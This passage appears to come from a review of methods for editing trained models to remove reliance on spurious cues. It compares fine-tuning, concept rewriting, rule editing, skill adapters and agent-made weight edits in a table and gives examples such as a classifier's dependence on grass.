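The results of ordinary fine-tuning varied widely across these comparisons. It failed to generalise from one snowy picture, but nearly matched or beat the skill adapters when it had suitable training examples. In the particle-physics model, it repaired the existing outputs better than it repaired the shared internal information. The alternatives can work with fewer examples of the desired behaviour, but they need other kinds of knowledge.

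| Method | What specifies the change | How it finds where to edit | A demanding check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Examples that cover the rule, or a loss written for the flaw | Gradients, in whichever layers the engineer selects | Cases where the cue and the right answer disagree |
| Concept rewriting (Santurkar and colleagues) | One to three image pairs with the concept marked | Trials on a validation set | Other classes that contain the concept |
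| Removing components (Shah and colleagues) | Target and reference examples | Tens of thousands of random trials per image | The same images with and without the cue |
| Rule editing (Wang and colleagues) | The rule's formula, description and a worked instance | Causal tracing | Problems with new numbers |
| Skill adapters (*LatentSkill*) | A written procedure, after training on many others | The hypernetwork generates changes for every layer | A kind of task left out of training |
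| Autoencoder edit (Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues) | Internal features that respond to the cue | Analysis of the attention heads | A new task that uses the same internal information |
| Weight edits by agents (Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues) | The predictions a repaired model should make | The agent's own investigation | A new task, and several separate runs |

A clean dataset can replace a known location, as in connectivity-based fine-tuning, but in most of these experiments someone had identified the cue before the repair began. Santurkar and colleagues suggest that their software for altering pictures could help identify such cues. When they changed the appearance of grass, an ImageNet classifier became 25% less accurate on croquet balls but no less accurate on collies, which revealed a reliance on grass that ordinary test accuracy would not have shown. The agents that repaired OmniLearned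 worked out for themselves which particles to ignore, by adding particles to jets and comparing the model's predictions with the desired ones. They could do this only because the physicists already knew the answer and had used it to produce the desired predictions.
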